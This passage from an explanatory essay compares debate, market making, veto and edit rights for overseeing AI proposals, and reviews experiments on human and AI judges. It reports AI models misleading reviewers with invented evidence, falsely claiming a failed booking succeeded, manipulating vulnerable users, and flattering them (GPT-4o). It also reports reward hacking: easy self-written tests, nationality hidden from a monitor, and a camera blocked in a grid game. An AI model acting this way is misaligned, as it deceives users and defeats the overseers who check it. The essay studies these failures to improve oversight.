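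| 3 | 0.05 | Step six misses older orders that customers cancel in the meantime. | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Nothing it can add moves the forecast. | 0.60 | 0 |

The engineer reads the three arguments and answers 0.60, since she isn't sure that anyone will cancel an order that night. Training penalises the predictor for the distance between each of its forecasts and her answer. Over many questions it learns to start near the final figure. The half-truth in round 1 then no longer benefits the trader, because the predictor has learned to account for the reply. When no argument moves the forecasts any more, the developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

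The trader starts with a half-truth because telling the engineer everything at once would have moved the forecast by only 0.40. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a similar example. One fact raises a buyer's estimate of an event from 0.1 to 0.4, and a second fact would bring it back to 0.2. A seller whose reward depends on the buyer's immediate change of mind does better by leaving out the second fact. Rating an AI's answer right after reading it creates the same incentive. Market making lets the trader earn something for the correction in the next round, but if the run in the table had stopped after round 1, the engineer would have been left with the half-truth.

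Hubinger also wants a trader that optimizes only for the current round, because one that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing its information in small pieces. A forecast that has stopped changing can still be wrong, since people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true reply.

The human contributes more in market making than in a debate, because she has to reach a conclusion of her own. In the yes-or-no version she gives a probability, and in the version for open questions she writes her final answer in words, which the predictor learns to forecast. The engineer could amend step six by writing "copy every order that has changed, as well as the new ones", even though nobody had offered her that change. But she writes answers only during training, and afterwards users receive the predictor's guess at what she would have written.

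One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that this asks too much of people. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. Debaters can halve the list ten times, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. A trader would have to show all 1,023 additions, because the judge has no reason to trust its subtotals. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's answers for the two halves. The commenter answered that people would then be trusting outputs they can't check, and that the reasoning could be circular. For example, the predictor's wrong answer to 8 − 5 could support its wrong answer to 2 + 5, and vice versa.

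Little testing has followed. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) built a toy version without the training step. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran the procedure with the same language model as both predictor and trader, for up to ten judgements per question, and compared the last judgement with the first. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for the Qwen models, depending on the test. For the GPT and Llama models, the average changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. The experiment shows that criticism can improve some models' answers, but because no human took part, it didn't test whether a model can forecast a person's considered view. The stopping rule was also loose. It counted a run as settled when the last three forecasts lay within 0.2 of one another, so a forecast could move from 0.41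 to 0.60, changing the answer from "no" to "yes", and still count as stable.

### One persuader or two

In an ordinary review, the agent that wrote the plan also explains why it is good, and the reviewer decides without hearing from an opponent. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy* and compare debate against it.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used longer debates about a text hidden from the judge and found that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between stronger language models also helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage,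 judges who heard a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one, so part of debate's early success came from debaters quoting text the judges could not see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on people, in which the debaters had no hidden text. The researchers asked 507 people about ten developments in science and technology that few of them would know well. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

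Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single persuader, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The persuader defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so a participant who simply believed the persuader would have done no better than chance. The gain from debate overstates its benefit because those judges started below 50%. Random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, and they finished less than 8 points above that.

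When Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not help.

AI judges did worse. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Their performance matters because developers want to use AI judges in training, where paying a person for every verdict would be too expensive.

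*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary review. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract grid puzzles, and a weaker model accepted or rejected the solution. In one condition, only the solver argued for its answer. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The rate of such mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

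In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked less after the critic gave its opinion, which they treated as testimony. So a second opinion can make a reviewer less careful. It helps if the critic knows more than the reviewer and she still verifies what it says. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

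#### When the persuader learns from the verdicts

The models in these experiments did not learn from the judge's verdicts. A model that is trained on those verdicts, and argues without an opponent, can discover what the judge fails to notice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a frozen, weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

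The critic could game the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but also excluded some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the critic did learn to win with spurious objections, although the solver's accuracy rose.

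Elasky and colleagues found that letting the solver and the critic rebut each other made no measurable difference to the verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round, in which the solver replied to the critic, made up for using an even weaker judge. A reply may matter more when both sides are learning to exploit the judge.

### What the judge loses by being unable to amend

The designs differ in what happens when every answer on offer is wrong.

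| Design | What the human supplies | If every answer on offer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two assigned answers | The name of the winner | She has to pick one of them |
| Debate in which the agents choose their answers | The name of the winner | The right answer can win only if an agent proposes it |
| One proposal and a critic | Acceptance or rejection | She can reject it and take the fallback |
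| Market making on open questions | Her own final answer | She can write a better one |

Carro and colleagues used assigned answers, one true and one false, which makes a judge who can only give a verdict look more accurate than she would be in real cases. Suppose she picks the right answer 80% of the time when it is one of the two. She will score 80% in an experiment that always includes it. If only 60% of real cases include the right answer, she will end up with it 48% of the time. If she could also reject both answers and write the right one herself, and did so in a quarter of the cases where both were wrong, she would reach 58%.

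How much a judge could gain by writing her own answer depends on how much she knows. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the grid puzzles. A perfect judge would have rejected its answers to the other 37.5% but had no way to replace them. The actual judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, so letting it write answers would have corrected at most a third of the stronger model's failures. On the programming problems, one judge could solve 65.2%, compared with the solver's 73.7%, so allowing only a verdict could waste much more of that judge's ability.

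A bare verdict also doesn't show how sure the judge is. In the 2023 debates about hidden texts, judges gave probabilities, so that someone who had learned little could report a figure near 50%. Confidence is informative. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read debates were right in 61.3% of their judgements overall, and in three quarters of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Those confident judgements were only 27.6% of the total, so a reviewer who acted only on them would leave most cases undecided and again depend on the fallback.

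Naming a winner can reward overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They propose a logarithmic score instead. The dishonest debater then scores slightly more than the honest one when the claim is true, but falls behind by about 260 times that margin when it is false, so honesty scores higher on average.

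The same researchers give the debaters some power to amend answers, while the judge still only chooses between what the debaters wrote. Each debater can propose alternatives to the other's answers on sub-questions, and the judge decides which answer is better without having to call either one true. A debater can also question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant, which makes it harder for the opponent to change its position later.

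There is only weak evidence that letting judges ask questions can make up for their not being able to edit. Elasky and colleagues dropped questions from their design after preliminary runs with one model showed no significant effect on accuracy, and they report that Khan and colleagues had found the same. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the persuader answered questions, but people's accuracy still did not improve. A question can bring out a fact that the proposer left out, but the reviewer first has to suspect that something is wrong, as with a veto or an edit.

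## What AI systems learn from approvals and from corrections

An ordinary reviewer's responses can train an agent in much the same way that a debate judge's verdicts train the debaters. When the engineer approves, rejects or edits a migration plan, she decides what happens to her own database. If the agent's developer trains on her response, she also influences what the agent later proposes to her and to other customers.

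### What one response contains

An approval or rejection carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show where the fault is. If the engineer rejects the ten-step plan, the developer learns only that she thought it worse than staying on the old server. If she approves it despite the fault in step nine, because she still wants the move, the developer sees the same "yes" that a perfect plan would get. If she instead changes "an hour" to "thirty days", the edit shows which step was wrong and what she wanted there.

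*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) identifies three training signals in a single edit. The edited text is an example to imitate. The original and edited versions form a preference pair, since the user presumably likes the edited version better. The amount the user changed is a penalty that training can try to reduce.

Developers usually train models on people's verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

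### Learning from imperfect corrections

A correction can be useful without being the best one possible. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out how much a system can learn from users who only improve on its proposals. They assume that an edit closes at least a fixed share, α, of the gap between the proposal and the best possible version:

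v(edit) − v(proposal) ≥ α × [v(best) − v(proposal)] − ξ

The slack, ξ, is how far a particular edit falls short of that standard. In the database example, the agent's plan is worth 6 to the engineer and the best version is worth 10. If an anchored engineer keeps the old database for only a day and this raises the plan's value to 7, she closes a quarter of the gap, so α is 0.25.

The learner describes each plan by a list of numerical features and gives every feature a weight, starting at zero. It proposes the plan with the highest weighted total. After the user edits a plan, the learner subtracts the original plan's features from the edited plan's and adds the difference to its weights. Suppose the user adds a month of retention, which also adds a month's rent. Both weights go up, so for a while the learner favors plans with higher rent. When the user later cuts the rent from another plan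 without changing the retention period, the weight on rent falls again.

Regret is the gap in value between what the system proposed and the best it could have proposed. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret after T rounds is at most

(average ξ)/α + 2RW/(α√T),

where R is the maximum size of a feature list and W is the size of the user's true weights. Four times as many edits halve the second term. If α halves, the user has to make four times as many edits to bring that term back to where it was. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. The first term never shrinks with time. If α is 0.25 and careless edits produce an average slack of 0.1, the guarantee can't fall below 0.4.

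By this measure, approving a mediocre plan teaches the learner very little. An engineer who has only a veto approves the plan worth 6 because rejecting it would leave her with 4. Her approval returns the plan unchanged, so the left side of the inequality is 0 and the slack is 4α. Dividing by α gives 4, the whole gap. If this happened in every round, the agent could keep offering plans worth 6 forever without violating the guarantee.

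Shivaswamy and Joachims used a study of 16 students who answered questions using Google to test whether real users provide useful corrections. They moved the results that each student clicked to the top of the list. The new ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order. But repairing a migration plan is harder than picking out a relevant web page, so an engineer's edits might be improvements less often.

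The theory also assumes that the user's values are a weighted sum of features and that the user and the system want the same thing. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that it further assumes the system has access to every feature the user cares about. If the agent's features don't include how long the old data survives, the agent can't learn from her edit to step nine.

### Learning a writer's preferences

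Language models can describe a preference in words, which partly avoids the need for a fixed list of features. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call their general approach PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. CIPHER works as follows:

1. The user edits a draft.
2. A language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief".
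3. The system stores the description with a record of the task.
4. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, merges them and writes the next draft accordingly.

The underlying model doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER cut total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A system that inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it to every document increased editing of summaries by about a third. In a small test, three people left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unedited, against 77% for a system that knew the right preference. They were editing to preferences the researchers had given them, not their own.

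Misra and colleagues studied what happens when users correct only some of what they dislike. They simulated "strong" users, who fix everything they dislike, and "weak" users, who fix only a few things at a time. They trained models on each group's edits to summaries, then measured how much editing a strong user still had to do, relative to the draft's length.

| What the model trained on | Later editing, if strong users supplied the edits | Later editing, if weak users supplied them |
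|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The edited text, as an example to copy | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Both versions, as a preference | 1.08 | 0.83 |

A half-finished edit is a poor example to copy, but it still shows how the user wants the text to change. Neither method was best in every case, though the preference method did better on emails with both groups. Misra and colleagues therefore keep several trained models and let the system shift towards the one whose output users edit least.

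Training on edits also works in a commercial product. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud ended up with after accepting, changing or ignoring its suggestions. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but acceptance doesn't establish that the code was correct. Echo treats code as final once the developer moves on to another part of the work, so the model also learns to reproduce bugs that nobody noticed.

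Asking for a reason can clarify what an edit means. In *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026), a tool for reviewing agents' work, users can attach a reason to an edit, and the agent stores it for later sessions. In one demonstration, a user asked for emoji and a lighter style in an email, and the agent used them in its next draft. A note such as "keep the data longer" would likewise stop an agent from concluding that the engineer likes rent. The paper reports demonstrations rather than a user study, so it isn't known how often busy reviewers would give reasons.

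### When approval is the target

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when training rewards approval itself. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 45 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, but the models' work was hardly more accurate.

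Reviewers were worse at spotting errors after the models had been trained. In one of the question-answering set-ups, they approved 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. Their approval rate for incorrect programs rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to run. This training weakened the protection that a veto gives, because people can only use a veto well if they can tell when something is wrong.

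In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user couldn't see that a booking had failed. The model learned to claim it had gone through, because admitting the error earned poor ratings. In therapy-style chats where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

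Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data to training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely changed its harmful behaviour. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. Still, the 2% result suggests that a developer who reads a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

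OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

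Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it and OpenAI went ahead. User approval was therefore part of both the training and the test, so the test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

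Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small bias among raters can grow. Suppose a user states a false belief, and answers that agree with it receive g more reward than answers that correct it. RLHF of strength β multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βg). If the model agreed half the time before training, it agrees 73% of the time when βg is 1 and 88% when βg is 2. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, it agrees just 2.7% of the time when βg is 1.

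Agreeing and correcting answers each receive a range of rewards, so whether sycophancy increases depends on the average of e^(βr) for each kind, where r is the reward. This average gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, a penalty of g returns the rate to the 50% seen before training but does not lower it further.

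### Approving each step on foresight

An agent can also learn to act early in a task in ways that make later approval more likely, because ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Suppose the migration agent earns a reward if step four finds no difference between the two copies of the database. It could learn to leave a table that is hard to migrate off the list it makes in step one, so that step four never checks that table.

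Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose breaking this link with *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful the reviewer expects it to be later. The agent's reward for step one then depends on what the reviewer thinks of the list, and the agent gains nothing at that point from making step four easier. It can still carry out long plans, but only if their steps make sense to her.

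Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- A model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA produced lower scores on the model's own tests but better programs.
- A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its summaries. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor missed. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
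- In a simple grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole under a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two. MONA did not.

The reviewer has to approve a step before seeing how it turns out. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden use of nationality returned. This restriction is unusual, since knowing the outcome would ordinarily help the reviewer judge the step.

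MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because flattery earns approval in a single step, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the person approving its actions. It also rules out good strategies that this person can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. They recommended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, rather than for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

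The method needs an approver with good judgement, and people can't approve every step of a long training run. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approver in the grid game with one learned from data. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect approver led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approver, Heath saw no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were far shorter than the originals, which probably explains much of this low rate. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approvers are safe, because an agent that rarely achieves anything also has little chance to cheat.

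### What reviewers leave alone

A developer could instead reward an agent for needing few edits, with a larger penalty for larger edits, as Gao and colleagues do. The penalty depends on how many words change, regardless of how much the change matters. Replacing "an hour" with "thirty days" affects two words and saves the database, while turning the plan into bullet points may affect every line. An agent that minimises this penalty therefore has more to gain from learning the engineer's taste in layout than from learning when to erase her data.

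An agent can also reduce the number of edits by making its errors harder to notice. The following figures are invented.

| Drafts | Errors per draft | Share the reviewer notices | Corrections | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| After training that halves the errors | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After training that makes errors half as noticeable | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

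The last two agents earn the same reward, though one leaves three times as many errors as the other. This incentive can shape an agent that doesn't intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever reduces corrections. The agent will first learn whichever of the two changes is easier. An agent that can predict the reviewer's corrections might also exaggerate to cancel them out, like the one that padded its server sizes.

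Using the edited text as an example doesn't remove the problem, because the model learns to copy text that still contains every error the reviewer missed and every mistake she added by overcorrecting. But an edit gives the developer more to inspect than a verdict does. An expert who reads the engineer's edits can see that she always fixes the layout and never touches the commands, which a list of approvals would not show.

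Studies of learning from edits have not yet tested for this kind of gaming. The simulated users in the experiments by Gao and by Misra checked drafts against a list of style preferences, so there were few hidden errors to miss. Wen and colleagues could detect the gap between approval and correctness only because they had the right answers. To detect this gap in a product, a developer needs experts to check a sample of unedited drafts thoroughly.

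### Predicting the next edit

An agent can exploit a reviewer's habits only if it can learn what they are. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, measured how well language models predict the changes people ask for, using 1,136 real ChatGPT conversations in which the user requested a change to code, a document or another text. With five guesses per request, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 47% of cases and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, in 10%. Guessing the same five popular requests every time would have succeeded in 17%.

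GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases where the request added no new information, such as a request for a shorter text, but in only 18% of cases where the request did add information. Kikuta also trained a filter that shows the guesses only when they are likely to be right. At one setting, the filter showed guesses in only 28% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 62% of those cases, compared with 47% of all cases, but the filter discarded most of the correct guesses.

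These results show that reviewers are partly predictable, but they don't show that models exploit this. Every conversation in the test contained a request for a change, so Kikuta measured whether models can predict what users will ask for, not which errors they will overlook. The models also weren't rewarded for avoiding edits. A model that foresees a request can use that knowledge honestly by making the change before anyone asks. The 18% figure supports edit rights, because it suggests that people often contribute facts the system could not have worked out for itself.

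Kikuta intends the guesses to be offered as buttons that users can click. This would save typing but also give the system some proposal power over the edits, and its guesses could anchor the user. Kikuta did not test whether suggestions change what people ask for.

In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the chance that an editor would change an answer, and sends the answer for review only if that chance exceeds a threshold. They prove that when review effort is limited, the best threshold is higher for answers that take more effort to check. For example, if the threshold were 10% plus 2 percentage points for each minute of checking, an answer that takes two minutes to check would need more than a 14% chance of an edit, and one that takes twenty minutes would need more than 50%. In tests on four sets of questions,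 the method missed fewer edits than asking a language model to choose which answers to review.

The risk is that some answers that need an edit are never checked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers need an edit, and the system sends 200 for review, including 80 of those 100. The other 20 are among the 800 it skipped, and their errors go unrecorded. If the editor misses an error in a reviewed answer, the system counts that answer as fine and may become less likely to send similar ones for review.

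Mirrokni and colleagues study how to find edits, not how an answering model might respond to being selected for review. But if a developer also rewarded that model for needing few edits, it could earn more reward by producing answers that the selector skips, including long ones that take a lot of work to check. Sending the editor a random sample of skipped answers would help expose this, but it is laborious when errors are rare. In the example, the editor would have to read an average of 40 skipped answers to find one that needed a change.

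## Randomised experiments on people checking AI answers and drafts

Sending an editor the answers that need checking helps only if she notices what is wrong with them. Several research groups have measured how well people do this by randomly assigning them to different versions of the same task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) came close to comparing a right to veto with a right to edit. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI.

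### Having to fix what you reject

Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. About half the participants only marked figures as correct or incorrect. The others also had to type in the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

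People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as wrong than people who only had to mark errors. They missed more errors but wrongly marked fewer correct figures, and they handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but accuracy did not differ between the groups in a regression that also took account of age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and attitudes to AI. Having to supply the right value seems mostly to have changed the kind of mistakes people made.

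In their abstract, Beck and colleagues stress that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. The abstract doesn't mention that people also overcorrected less and that accuracy didn't fall. A manager who read only the abstract might drop the requirement to get more accurate data, but the results give no reason to expect an improvement.

A plausible reason people overcorrect less when they have to supply a value is that they must first find a better figure in the table, and those who can't find one may decide that the AI was right after all. Having to find a figure also gives a tired reviewer a reason to let an error pass.

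Whether this trade is worth it depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is. Suppose the requirement raises undercorrection by 3 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 9, which would fit the small gain in accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, reviewers miss one or two more errors and mark about 85 fewer right answers as wrong. That is a good trade for a spreadsheet of emissions, but it may not be if the wrong answers are commands that erase a database.

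The experiment tested a duty to correct rather than a right to edit. An engineer with a right to edit can rewrite step nine or simply say no. Participants who had to supply a value couldn't say no without extra work, so the experiment in effect compared an easy veto with a harder one. It more closely resembles the University of Kent's example of an interface that demands a written justification for every rejection. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones they flag, so that nobody avoids flagging an error to save work.

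The accuracy figures also leave out the main benefit of editing. A participant who marked a wrong number as incorrect scored a success whatever value she typed in its place, so the 68% doesn't measure how often people ended up with the right number.

#### If the AI had chosen its errors

Beck and colleagues wrote the AI's answers themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. Nobody selected the errors to get past a reviewer, but the results suggest that doing so could matter a lot, because some kinds of error were far easier to catch than others.

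| Kind of error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |

If an AI made equal numbers of all four kinds of error (counting wrong year and wrong category separately), reviewers would miss about a third of them. If it made only rule-breaking errors, reviewers would miss 69%, at least until they caught on. Accuracy differed by 2 points between the two interfaces, so which errors an AI makes could matter far more than whether reviewers have to supply a correction.

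The experiment gives some reassurance about another kind of gaming, in which an AI wins people's trust with good early answers. The first three figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. However, each participant saw only ten tables, and an agent may work with the same engineer for months.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but those who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than the sceptics did. This is a correlation, since attitudes can't be randomly assigned, but it suggests that a company that picks its reviewers from its keenest AI users may be picking people who miss more errors.

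### Forecasts that people may adjust

A reviewer who can't change a proposal may refuse it even when it is better than what she would do herself. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with a forecasting task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 American high-school students to predict the student's percentile on a standardised mathematics test (a student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of test-takers).

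The participants could get help from a statistical model, and they knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, people who chose the model could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% chose it. The second and third groups made more accurate forecasts than the first, because more of their members used the model and it was better than most people.

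Dietvorst and colleagues then varied the size of the permitted adjustment in an experiment with 816 people online.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

The last three groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the model. People apparently wanted some control over the forecasts but cared little about how much they had.

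This gives a proposer an easy way to win acceptance. A change of 2 percentiles barely affects a forecast, yet being allowed to make one led about a fifth of the participants to accept a model they would otherwise have refused. They benefited because the model wasn't designed to mislead them. If its designers had made every forecast 10 percentiles too high, someone with a limit of 2 could have removed at most a fifth of the bias. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model also rated its performance more highly than people who couldn't, so a token right to edit may increase trust in a biased system.

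The group that couldn't change the forecasts had an unusual kind of binary veto. They made a single decision about all 20 forecasts before seeing any of them, and if they rejected the model, they had to use their own forecasts, which were usually worse. The engineer with the ten-step plan can at least read it before she decides. The result is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to accept a system in advance than of how well they use a veto case by case.

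A fourth group in the first experiment saw each of the model's forecasts and could change it freely. Their final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the model's forecast. Anchoring helped here because it kept them from making very large errors.

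#### The same task with a different comparison

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same task to 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. In one group, each estimate became the participant's final answer, while in the other, participants could adjust it as much as they liked.

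Letting people make adjustments increased the algorithm's share of the choices from 66% to 73%. It also made the final answers slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People who could make adjustments nonetheless felt more confident about their answers.

The same kind of right to adjust forecasts improved them in one experiment and made them worse in the other because the two experiments used different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared adjustable forecasts with a choice that led many people to rely on their own poor guesses, while Sele and Chugunova compared them with estimates that nobody could change. Letting staff adjust a good model's forecasts therefore helps a company if they would otherwise ignore the model, but may reduce accuracy a little if they would have used it anyway.

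People changed 63% of the estimates, and the average adjustment was 6.9 percentiles, counting unchanged estimates as zero. The average error rose by only 0.6, so the helpful and harmful edits must have nearly cancelled out. This is roughly what one would expect, because the participants got no feedback and had no information beyond the nine facts the algorithm used.

Sele and Chugunova were most worried by how people handled the largest errors. People adjusted 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the worst estimates by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

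That verdict on the reviewers seems too harsh. An estimate is far off when a student did much better or worse than the nine facts would suggest, and reviewers can't see this on the screen. An engineer who knows that customers often cancel orders at night has information of her own, and she might well use it to catch a large error. The experiment does show that a person's presence alone doesn't ensure that large errors are caught.

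None of these researchers gave the same proposals to two randomly assigned groups, one that could only accept or reject them and one that could also edit them. That comparison would need the same fallback for both groups and a score for the final outcome, including the quality of the edits. It would also need some proposals from an AI that was trying to get its own way. Neither forecasting model was doing that. Their errors came from the difficulty of the task, and they didn't inflate their numbers to offset expected edits.

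### Drafts with the errors left in

A reviewer checks a number by comparing it with a table. A draft can have errors in many more places, and she can overlook one sentence while improving another.

In a simulation, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the US Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Another did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

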